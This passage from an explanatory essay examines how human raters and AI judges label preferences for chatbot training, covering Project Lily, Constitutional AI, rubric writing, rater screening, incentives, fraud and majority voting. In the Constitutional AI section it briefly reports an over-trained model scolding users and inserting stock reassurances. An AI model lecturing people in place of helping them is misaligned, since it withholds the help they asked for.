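Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this effect in 14 datasets that test language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples. The team identified the most common word pattern in each dataset's examples, then searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the questions. One dataset tests common sense about how long events last. All three of its examples used the words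 "how long", and so did 88% of the questions, although workers could have asked about "the duration" instead.

Some of these patterns are simply common English. In one dataset, about 40% of the workers' questions began with "what" and a verb such as "is", but only one in seven of the examples did, so the pattern is hard to attribute to the instructions. Better evidence that examples influence workers comes from two datasets for which Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples. The pattern was much rarer without them. They also found that a longer list of examples doesn't necessarily help, and they suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool.

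The workers in that study wrote questions and did not compare answers, so the percentages don't apply to preference labels, but the risk is similar. If every example of a harmful answer in the medical guidelines contains a dose, raters may treat any number as a sign of harm.

Finally, the owner tries the draft on raters and on people whom the answers will affect. For paracetamol, these could include pharmacists, carers and people with liver disease, who may need a lower limit. Before most of the labelling begins, a pilot can reveal that a category requires too much guesswork, as was the case with OpenAI's "potentially harmful". The owner chooses whom to invite and which objections will change the draft. The owner's raters may also not speak frankly. Miceli and Posada found instructions with warnings such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Workers could report a faulty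 interface but had little room to question the labels, so a pilot with people in that position will mostly reveal problems with the interface.

### Project Lily

OpenAI's Project Lily became public through leaked documents. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the technology site 404 Media in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractor reads a conversation and a summary of the user's earlier dealings with ChatGPT, and writes down what the user was trying to do. The contractor then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from 1 to 7.

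OpenAI wanted replies with less flattery, fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the rules on claiming human experience say ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but should not write "as a chef, I like to...".

Some of this improves on InstructGPT, whose raters could not see the context of a prompt. Writing down the user's aim first also resembles the advice to state criteria before choosing, though the contractor can only guess at the aim. The single rating is weaker because it combines several qualities. A score of 4 might reflect flattery, emojis or a missed question, and the owner would have to read the written critique to find out which.

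The contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Answer B in the paracetamol example, which is brief and sober but doesn't mention cold remedies, could therefore score well. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. If so, OpenAI still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against a pleasant tone, and that weighting may matter more than either set of guidelines.

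One contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. When two rules conflict, two careful raters can disagree because each followed a different one, and the owner may mistake their disagreement for poor work.

### How an AI judge turns a principle into a label

An AI judge also needs a question, a fixed set of answers and some examples. Constitutional AI, a method from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, puts all of them in a single prompt. The model under training first writes two answers to a message meant to provoke a harmful answer. A program then picks one of 16 written principles at random. One principle is a question about which response is less harmful, followed by an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The prompt contains a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle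 and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:".

The judge is a language model, so it gives every possible next word a probability. The program takes the probabilities of (A) and (B) and rescales them to add up to 1. If (A) has 0.6 and (B) has 0.2, the label for A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The reward model learns from that fraction, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the two responses' scores. A single human rater's choice of A would usually count as 1.

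Fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The team therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%, which caps the score gap at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The limit appears in none of the 16 principles, but it affects how strongly every label counts.

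Drawing principles at random also ranks them implicitly. Suppose answer A is better under 12 of the 16 principles and answer B under the other four. If the judge is confident, about three-quarters of the labels on such pairs will go to A, even if the four principles favouring B matter more. Whoever writes the principles can therefore give a concern extra weight by including it twice in different words.

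Bai, Kadavath and colleagues called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought a larger group should rewrite them. They could change the model's behaviour quickly by editing the principles. When trained for too long, the model scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve. A similar correction with human raters would have required new guidelines and another round of paid labelling. Some developers now publish their principles and revise them periodically.

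People still supplied part of the training data, which combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the AI judge with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from human raters. Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, those trained with the AI judge were less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. The test was a little unfair to the human labels, because raters had produced them under instructions that rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic later discouraged such answers and told the crowdworkers in the final comparison to prefer answers that gave reasons, so the models trained on the earlier labels were marked down for evasiveness.

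### Rubrics and the people who write them

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge marks separately. A rubric for the paracetamol question might award five points for the correct daily limit, two for the four-hour gap, four for a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol, and two for suggesting a pharmacist. Answer B earns 7 of the 13 points and answer A earns 2. If the rubric's author adds a line that deducts six points for giving a figure without the warning, B drops to 1 point and A wins. The judges have no say in that change, even if they agree on every mark.

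AI companies buy rubrics because few kinds of work can be tested automatically. A program can be run to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies pay professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this business for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, and 科技迷M (2026) gives a Chinese version of it in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*.

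One of the workers, a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric, a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers grade the rubrics, or use them to grade chatbots' answers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for.

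A rubric written from one ideal answer can be biased, because its criteria may describe that answer instead of what good answers have in common. For example, a marketer who prefers short sentences may write a criterion for them. Katya also couldn't fit her criteria to their use because she didn't know what it was. The client can presumably reject a rubric, so it remains the label owner, but it is unlikely to study every line of thousands of rubrics. Much of the power to define good work in detail therefore passes to writers and reviewers who don't know what the rubrics are for.

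Some clients want rubrics only for tasks that current models fail, which workers call "stumpers". This steers training towards a model's weaknesses, but it fills the data with awkward tasks that ordinary users may rarely ask for. One retail specialist, whose time allowance kept shrinking, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Data companies forbid using AI this way because they sell the work as human knowledge.

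### How much room the principles leave

Even careful principles leave some comparisons open. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with a judge's discretion. Legal rules either apply or don't, but courts have to weigh principles such as free expression and public safety against each other. Courts also build up precedents that later courts can review, whereas a rater who chooses answer A records the choice but not the reason.

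Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of answers into three cases. A pair is a consensus if one answer fits at least one principle better and the other fits none better. It is a conflict if each answer fits some principle better, as with the two paracetamol answers. It is a case of indifference if neither answer fits any principle better, and the judge may choose for any reason.

The team applied this to two public sets of safety comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness data (HH) and a dataset from Peking University (PKU). It used as principles the 21 statements that researchers had used to start the public constitution experiment. GPT-4o judged every pair against each principle separately. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were consensus or indifference.

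The team then measured how human raters and models used their latitude. "Arbitrariness" is the share of consensus pairs on which a judge picks the answer that fits the principles worse. When principles conflicted, the team counted how often a judge sided with each one and turned the results into priority scores, using the same sigmoid formula as a reward model. If a judge sides with accuracy over politeness in three conflicts out of four, accuracy scores 1.10 higher. "Discrepancy" is the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite orders, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones.

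| Judge | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from human raters, HH | Discrepancy from human raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
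| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The figures don't support a verdict as harsh as that of Buyl and colleagues, who conclude that human raters often use their discretion arbitrarily and liken current practice to a kangaroo court. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, and the company had told them to use their own idea of harm. A consensus may also rest on a single principle if the other twenty don't favour either answer. And because GPT-4o decided which answer fitted each principle, some of the 28.9% may be GPT-4o's errors rather than the raters', a limitation the team acknowledges. GPT-4o itself scored under 1%, where a coin toss would score 50%, because it was mostly being compared with its own judgements.

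The discrepancy figures are more informative, although they too depend on GPT-4o's sorting of the conflicts. The reward models matched the raters' priorities fairly well. The Llama model that the team trained against such a reward model did not, and its discrepancy hardly changed from 69.0% before that training. The owner could therefore write a good scheme, collect consistent labels and fit an accurate reward model, and still end up with a chatbot with different priorities. But the team measured the chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better. An 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, may be poor at such comparisons even if its own answers have improved.

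The owner can't remove discretion by writing more text. Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles reduce conflicts but tend to leave more pairs that no principle settles, while extra principles settle more pairs but are likely to create new conflicts. For the paracetamol question, a rule about cold remedies would help the man who has taken one but wouldn't apply to most other headaches.

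### Whether AI judges reduce bias

Supporters of AI judges can fairly claim that a model doesn't get tired and that it works from written instructions outsiders can read. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues note that developers often keep human labels private, and that even when they publish them, nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. A list of 16 principles fits on a page or two. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also concede that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made.

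AI judges are not clearly more accurate than people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, relabelled comparisons that people had already checked. A language model alone matched the original labels on 75% of uncontroversial comparisons and 63% of potentially controversial ones, while people working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. Language models guided by people matched 87% and 77%, or 93% and 84% when the system also retrieved similar examples for them. People working on the project, including some of the paper's authors, made the original labels, so the test measures agreement with the team's own judgement. Even so, the model alone did worst, and the gap was widest on controversial comparisons, where bias is hardest to spot.

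AI judges have biases too. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*, they relied on superficial cues, and the paper warns against treating them as a simple replacement for people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reviews evidence that language models give too little weight to material in the middle of a long prompt, so the order of the criteria in a rubric may affect the result. It also points out that training on human preferences leaves models favouring certain styles of answer, and answers in certain positions, so an AI judge can repeat the habits of the raters it was meant to replace.

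These biases matter more because every copy of a judge shares them. The Condorcet arithmetic assumes independent raters, so it doesn't apply to copies of one model. Eleven copies that always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one. Varying the principles, as Constitutional AI does, may make the errors vary somewhat, but the same model still applies every principle.

An AI judge is therefore a good way to correct a bias that raters have and the owner doesn't. If raters reward long answers out of habit, the owner can write a principle against padding and have the judge apply it to every pair, provided the judge doesn't share the habit. An AI judge is a poor way to correct the owner's bias, because if the owner leaves a category out of its scheme, as the client did in the Sofia face-labelling project, the judge will leave it out every time.

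Choosing the judge model gives the owner a second source of power, which readers of the principles can't see. On the same pairs from the HH data, DeepSeek-V3's ranking of the 21 principles had a discrepancy of 52.8% from the human raters' ranking, compared with about 36% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard errors are five to seven points, so the gap is probably real. DeepSeek-V3 also put more weight on being helpful than the other two did. An owner could therefore shift its labels towards helpfulness by switching judges, without changing the principles. Newer models may rank the principles differently again, so a routine upgrade could also shift the labels by accident.

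Human raters make such a change harder, because they have their own opinions and can complain about the instructions. The contractor on Project Lily noticed that the guidelines contradicted one another and told a journalist. An AI judge given contradictory guidelines will usually return a label anyway.

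## Selecting, testing and paying raters

Human raters have their own opinions, so the owner of a labelling scheme that wants hundreds of them to apply its definitions consistently has to check their labels and decide what to do about raters who apply the definitions differently. The usual checks can catch careless raters, but many also catch careful raters who disagree with the owner.

### From the entry test to removal

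Raters usually have to apply the scheme owner's definitions in an entry test, where they label items that already have reference answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, admitted only people who matched at least 90% of its answer keys. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which describes a dataset of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising labelled by sentiment, required a kappa of at least 0.65. All 14 applicants passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

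Testing continues after raters qualify. The Bangladesh team hid reference items among the real ones at a rate of 2%. Raters who scored below the threshold on these items had to stop, retrain on ambiguous cases and qualify again, and the team reviewed their recent batches. This is milder than dismissal, but the retraining teaches raters the team's reading of the most ambiguous comments.

Owners also audit finished work. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, the intermediary AIJet Data supplied 70 full-time crowdworkers, and its quality team checked each batch first. The researchers accepted work only if agreement on the inspected batches reached 90%. At first the two sides disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless, and about how an assistant should discuss gun control or legalising marijuana. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over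 two months.

The researchers blamed the early disagreement on criteria that were too simple, and better criteria probably explain some of the rise in agreement. Agreement may also have risen because the raters learned which answers about gun control the inspectors would accept.

Time limits also affect what raters treat as a good answer, though less visibly. OnLabor (2023), a blog about labour law, summarised a Bloomberg report on subcontractors who rated the answers of Google's chatbot for as little as $14 an hour. Some had to rate answers about medicine doses without the background knowledge or the time to check them. A rater in that position can't look up the daily limit when she compares the two paracetamol answers, so she is likely to judge them by tone or length, even if the guidelines require her to judge accuracy.

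Task owners also control raters by withholding pay and banning them. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reproduces instructions to workers who label laser scans of streets. They must check the whole scene for a certain fault before starting, and they "will NOT get paid" for working on a scene that has it. Other instructions include the threat of a ban. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people label data, cites research in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. It adds that unclear instructions often cause the rejections, so workers lose pay because of the task owner's mistakes.

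### Two choices in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each test. They also scored the replies that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7. "Sensitive" covered anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text, so the flagging test partly measured whether applicants found the same things upsetting as the researchers did.

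The team also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group, so the screen doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which suggests that OpenAI's main result didn't depend on the screen. But that comparison was easy, since raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the two groups would agree on harder ones.

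Bai and colleagues chose Anthropic's raters for their writing and let them disagree with the researchers about harm. They also banned a few people for very poor work, and on MTurk they invited only workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. Data from MTurk's wider and international workforce had looked considerably worse on spot-checks, though the team did not study this systematically.

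Bai and colleagues also found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. MTurk workers, who were paid per task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

### Screening in 2025 and 2026

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no information about how OpenAI screened raters for GPT-4 or later work. Evidence about current practice comes mostly from workers, leaked documents and smaller research projects.

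Intermediary firms now do much of the selecting. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, applicants to firms such as Mercor and Micro1 have a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers, counts their "ums" and words per minute, and treats cadence as a sign of logical thinking. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. A hesitant speaker may be an excellent judge of medical advice, so this test could reject good raters before they label anything.

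Bianet also interviewed a freelance communications expert working for one of these firms on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and colleagues worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts. Bianet relies on a few anonymous workers and forum posts, so it can't show how common these conditions are.

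Intermediaries keep records of individual raters too. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI left spreadsheets in public Google Docs that listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating".

### Learning to predict the owner

Suppose a rater compares the two paracetamol answers and thinks that B, which gives the daily limit, is better. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner chose A, the cautious answer. The task pays 50 cents if her label matches the reference answer and nothing otherwise. Labelling B earns her 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average, and labelling A earns 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents. Labelling A pays better whenever the probability that the owner chose A is above one half. Her own opinion affects her pay only if it helps her estimate that probability.

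Hidden tests have the same effect even when they are rare. Suppose every task pays 50 cents, 2% of tasks are tests that the rater can't distinguish from the rest, and failing one costs her $20 in future work. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner's answer is A, labelling B has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = 32 cents, and labelling A has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.2 × $20 = 8 cents. Predicting the owner's answer therefore saves her 24 cents, nearly half the pay for the task. She has this incentive on every task because any of them could be a test. Her predictions improve if the owner explains her failures. Paying for agreement with other raters would instead encourage her to predict the majority.

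Fieldwork suggests that workers do reason this way. *The Data-Production Dispositif* found managers at an Argentine outsourcing company encouraging workers to think about "what the client might want", as the team that classified vehicles in Buenos Aires had tried to do. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), an earlier version of *CrowdWorkSheets*, adds that workers often assume clients know best, because clients supply the data and the categories. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling. They say that the threat of non-payment makes workers in poorer countries suppress their own views, and they call the result "performative alignment". Most of this evidence concerns the pressure on workers and doesn't establish how many labels that pressure changes.

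An owner that wants raters to extend its own judgement needs them to predict what it would decide. If it wants evidence or the public's opinion instead, those predictions give it a copy of its own view, and hiring more raters doesn't help because they are all estimating that same view.

### A test that removes a minority

Screening can also change the labels even when every rater reports an honest opinion. Suppose 80% of the raters in a pool tend to share the owner's view of harm and 20% don't. The owner writes a test with 70% ordinary items, on which careful people agree, and 30% contested items, on which informed raters persistently disagree, such as whether refusing to give a paracetamol dose is worse than giving one.

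| Group | Share of pool | Match on ordinary items | Match on contested items | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 95% | 90% | 93.5% |
| Minority | 20% | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |

The majority scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935, and the minority scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. With a cut-off of 0.75, the owner removes the minority raters, although the two groups are equally accurate on the ordinary items.

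Before the removal, which leaves only the majority, the share of raters who support the owner's answer on a contested item is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose that answer or both reject it, so the probability that they agree is 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.62. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap in reward scores of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
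|---|---|---|
| Support for the owner's answer on contested items | 74% | 90% |
| Chance that two raters agree on a contested item | 62% | 82% |
| Chance that two raters agree on an ordinary item | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Reward gap on contested items | 1.05 | 2.20 |

Although nobody changed their mind, the owner sees higher agreement and a more confident reward model, and may conclude that the labels have improved. Training will now push the chatbot about twice as hard towards the owner's side of the contested questions.

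Detailed guidelines can raise agreement scores, as they did in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so Munir and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that high scores require owners to eliminate divergent raters or labels. But removing raters or labels can produce a similar rise, and an owner that looks only at the total score can't tell which caused it.

With a stricter cut-off, fewer contested items are enough to exclude minority raters. If c is the contested share of the test, minority raters score 0.95 − 0.85c on average. Their average falls below 75% when c is above about 24%, and below 90%, the standard in *Safe RLHF*, when c is above about 6%. Majority raters average at least 90% whatever the value of c. An owner that raises its standard to get more careful work could remove most of the raters who disagree with it on only a few test questions.

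Longer tests don't solve the problem either. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that a small set of reference answers gives inaccurate estimates of a worker's reliability, which is a good reason to use more of them. But with 20 items, six of them contested, and a pass mark of 15, a minority rater in this example has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, the chance is about 2%. Hidden tests that accumulate over months would therefore remove dissenters more reliably than a short entry test.

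The example's numbers are invented, and real opinions don't divide into two neat blocks. An owner would have to measure how much of its own test is contested to know how much the effect matters.

### Carelessness, fraud and hidden use of AI

Owners still need to screen raters, because people who click at random shrink reward gaps just as accidental misclicks do. Random clicks don't reflect opinions, so removing these raters restores the gaps without losing any.

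Some raters cheat. Futurism cites internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a programme that was supposed to provide experts to train Google's AI systems. Over 11 months in 2023 and 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and many still got paid. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts on AI-training platforms. An entry test does little to prevent fraud with traded accounts, because the person who passes it may not be the person who does the work.

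One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told 404 Media that they sabotaged the data by either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor explained that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". The contractor doubted that this had much effect, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

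Undisclosed use of AI is the hardest of these problems to detect. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on September 22 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost work for using it. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that colleagues had been removed. One of the three admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It is unclear how many people have been removed. One contractor said "tons", and the projects can involve more than 10,000 people.

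The ban makes sense because raters who secretly paste comparisons into the same chatbot produce labels that look like independent human votes but share that chatbot's errors. They would probably also agree more often, so a check based on agreement would reward them. An owner that wants a model's opinion can run an AI judge itself, with principles it has chosen.

Enforcement of the rule against using AI is less sound. The documents tell reviewers, who are contractors themselves, not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. The documents tell them to look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Reviewers mustn't tell raters why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an innocent rater who works quickly and uses many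 dashes with no specific accusation to answer.

### Testing for care without testing opinion

The simplest remedy is to keep contested items out of any test that affects pay or employment. In the worked example, majority and minority raters both match the answer key on 95% of ordinary items. Suppose a test has 20 of these items, each with two labels to choose from, and a pass mark of 15. Both groups would almost always pass. Someone clicking at random would pass about 2% of the time, and someone deliberately picking the worst answers would have virtually no chance.

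The pass mark has to be high enough that raters are unlikely to pass by guessing. *Data Bias According to Bipol* (2024) took its 30 test items from data that earlier raters had labelled unanimously, which is a sensible way to avoid contested items, but it required only 16 correct answers. If there were two possible labels, a rater guessing at random would pass about 43% of the time.

Uncontested test items are harder to identify than they seem. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, had five trained raters label each of 3,901 cases. It dropped the 22 cases on which fewer than four raters agreed with its own label, along with others built from the same templates. In the worked example, about 61% of contested items would pass this four-out-of-five rule, because most panels of five contain at most one or two minority raters. If the minority raters had already been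 removed, 92% would pass. An owner should therefore choose its test items before it screens any raters, and should use larger panels chosen to include people likely to disagree.

Attention checks can test care more directly, but they have to resemble the task. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* notes that workers easily spot a question such as "What is the third word on this page?" and can pass it while doing the real work badly. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a better design, in which researchers made small changes to existing answers that plainly lowered their quality in one respect, and removed raters who repeatedly missed them. Separately, they compared the raters with a more experienced team on 210 examples to measure how well the raters understood the guidelines. In an answer about paracetamol, an owner could change "eight tablets" to "eighty", which raters who read the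 answer would object to whatever they thought about caution.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments about immigrants, shows how tests of raters' care can become mixed with tests of their opinions. It excluded one rater who passed two of three attention checks, below its 80% cut-off. With three checks, that cut-off requires a perfect score, and a rater who notices 95% of such checks would still fail about one time in seven. The study also excluded a rater who passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of 0.13 with the other raters on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That rater may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative, and low agreement can't show which.

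Repeating some items later would help distinguish raters who hold a minority view from those who click at random. In the worked example, if raters judged a contested item afresh each time, majority and minority raters would both give the same label twice about 82% of the time, and random clickers only half the time. But careful raters with no firm view of a hard question may also change their answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes another method, a validation step that Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier published in 2008. This step tries to predict whether each disagreement came from a lapse of attention or a difference of opinion, so it judges a rater's reliability item by item.

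None of these tests would catch raters who use AI, because a chatbot reads carefully and usually gives the same answer when asked again. Asking raters to explain a few recent labels in a short conversation would be fairer than counting the dashes in their writing. Raters can normally defend their own unusual opinions but may struggle to justify a choice they copied from a chatbot. These conversations cost money, so an owner would probably reserve them for raters it already suspects. Paying by the hour and allowing enough time would also reduce the temptation to use AI.

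The owner can also remove raters' incentive to predict its views. If disagreement on contested items carries no penalty, the rater comparing paracetamol answers no longer gains 24 cents by choosing A. But this works only if she knows about the rule and believes it, and Bianet's account suggests that many raters would not.

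## Combining the labels when raters disagree

An owner that keeps its dissenting raters still has to decide what to do with their labels. Suppose ten raters compare the two paracetamol answers, and six choose A, which sends the man to a pharmacist, while four choose B, which states the daily limit. A wins a majority vote, but whether it should win depends on why the other four chose B.

### Why raters disagree

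One of the four dissenting raters may have pressed the wrong button. Another may have taken "better" to mean "more informative" while the majority took it to mean "safer". The other two may have understood the question and think that a man in pain should get a figure, or they may have had no opinion and picked the answer on the right of the screen.

| Cause | What happens when the owner asks again | What the owner can do |
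|---|---|---|
| A slip | The rater usually corrects it | Collect more labels |
| A different reading of the question | Same answer, but the rater's reasons reveal the different reading | Rewrite the question |
| Different values | Same answer, from a rater who reads the question as the others do | Decide how much each view should count |
| No opinion | The answer changes with the day, the wording or the order | Discard the label or offer "cannot judge" |

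Only a difference in values calls for a voting rule. The other causes call for better data.

Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (no opinion), constructed preferences (made up on the spot) and measurement artefacts (caused by a faulty task or careless reading). To tell these apart, they propose asking raters about the same item again on another day, in different words, or with the two answers in reverse order, and checking whether raters answer consistently across items on one theme. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these tests, so the owner has to ask raters for their reasons to catch such misunderstandings.

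### Evidence that values divide raters

In one study from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their own attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, and raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate those five as less racist (r = −0.57). Beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation between raters in these racism scores (0.57² ≈ 0.33). The rater's own race mattered less. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59.

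The other study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, had 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters scored each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again scored anti-Black posts lower, although some of the other links weakened or disappeared. Sap and colleagues also found that PerspectiveAPI, a widely used tool for detecting toxic text, gave anti-Black posts scores that better matched those of raters with more racist beliefs.

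These results are good evidence that disagreement can be systematic, but they also make it harder to argue that every sincere view deserves equal weight. If the most tolerant ratings of racist posts come from people with racist beliefs, the scheme's owner has a reason to discount those ratings, at least if it wants to know whether the posts are racist, though it has to count them if it is polling the public.

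In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared a crowd's safety labels with those of a company's own experts. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, but here 123 American raters judged every conversation against 16 safety questions. The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The majority label from the remaining raters differed from the experts' label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

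The experts were in-house staff who write rater guidelines, so this comes close to directly comparing a label owner with the public. Random mistakes can't explain much of the gap, because they largely cancel out in a vote of 104 people. The experts may have known the policy better, or the crowd may have tolerated more. Aroyo and colleagues concede they still need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise.

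A newer dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' backgrounds explain little of the variation in their harm scores. In it, 100 people scored 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to combine. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

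Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data lies between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Sap and colleagues found stronger links, but they used posts chosen to touch on the beliefs in question, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, an owner that balances its panel by age, sex and race shouldn't assume it has captured the range of opinion about harm.

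### The case against majority voting

Munir and colleagues call the usual response to disagreement a "consensus trap". In their view, owners treat raters as faulty sensors and correct their labels by majority vote, which replaces minority views with the view of the largest group. They say this usually favours a Western, white, male perspective.

The arithmetic supports part of the complaint. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A. If each comparison goes to one random rater, 60% of the labels favour A and the reward gap is 0.41. If each goes to a panel of five and the owner keeps only the majority vote, about 68% of the labels favour A and the gap rises to 0.77. With 80% support, the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.79. The owner has paid for five times as many labels and trained a reward model whose gap is about twice what the raters' preferences justify. The owner could have avoided this inflation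 by training on the share of votes for each answer.

The review is weaker evidence of how often such harm occurs. Munir and colleagues selected their 346 papers from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. Conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and ethics supplied 291 of them, and the two large machine-learning and language-processing conferences supplied only 55. The search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality" as well as neutral ones such as "ground truth". This is a sensible way to collect criticisms of labelling, but it can't show what share of labelling projects deserve them.

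Munir and colleagues want owners to preserve disagreement and, where the stakes are high, to let raters discuss it. They cite research in conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%. They think only discussion among local experts could resolve it. Discussion could also show that raters have read a question differently. But preserving disagreement makes sense only if the raters who disagree hold actual views on the question.

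### Evidence that some raters have no opinion

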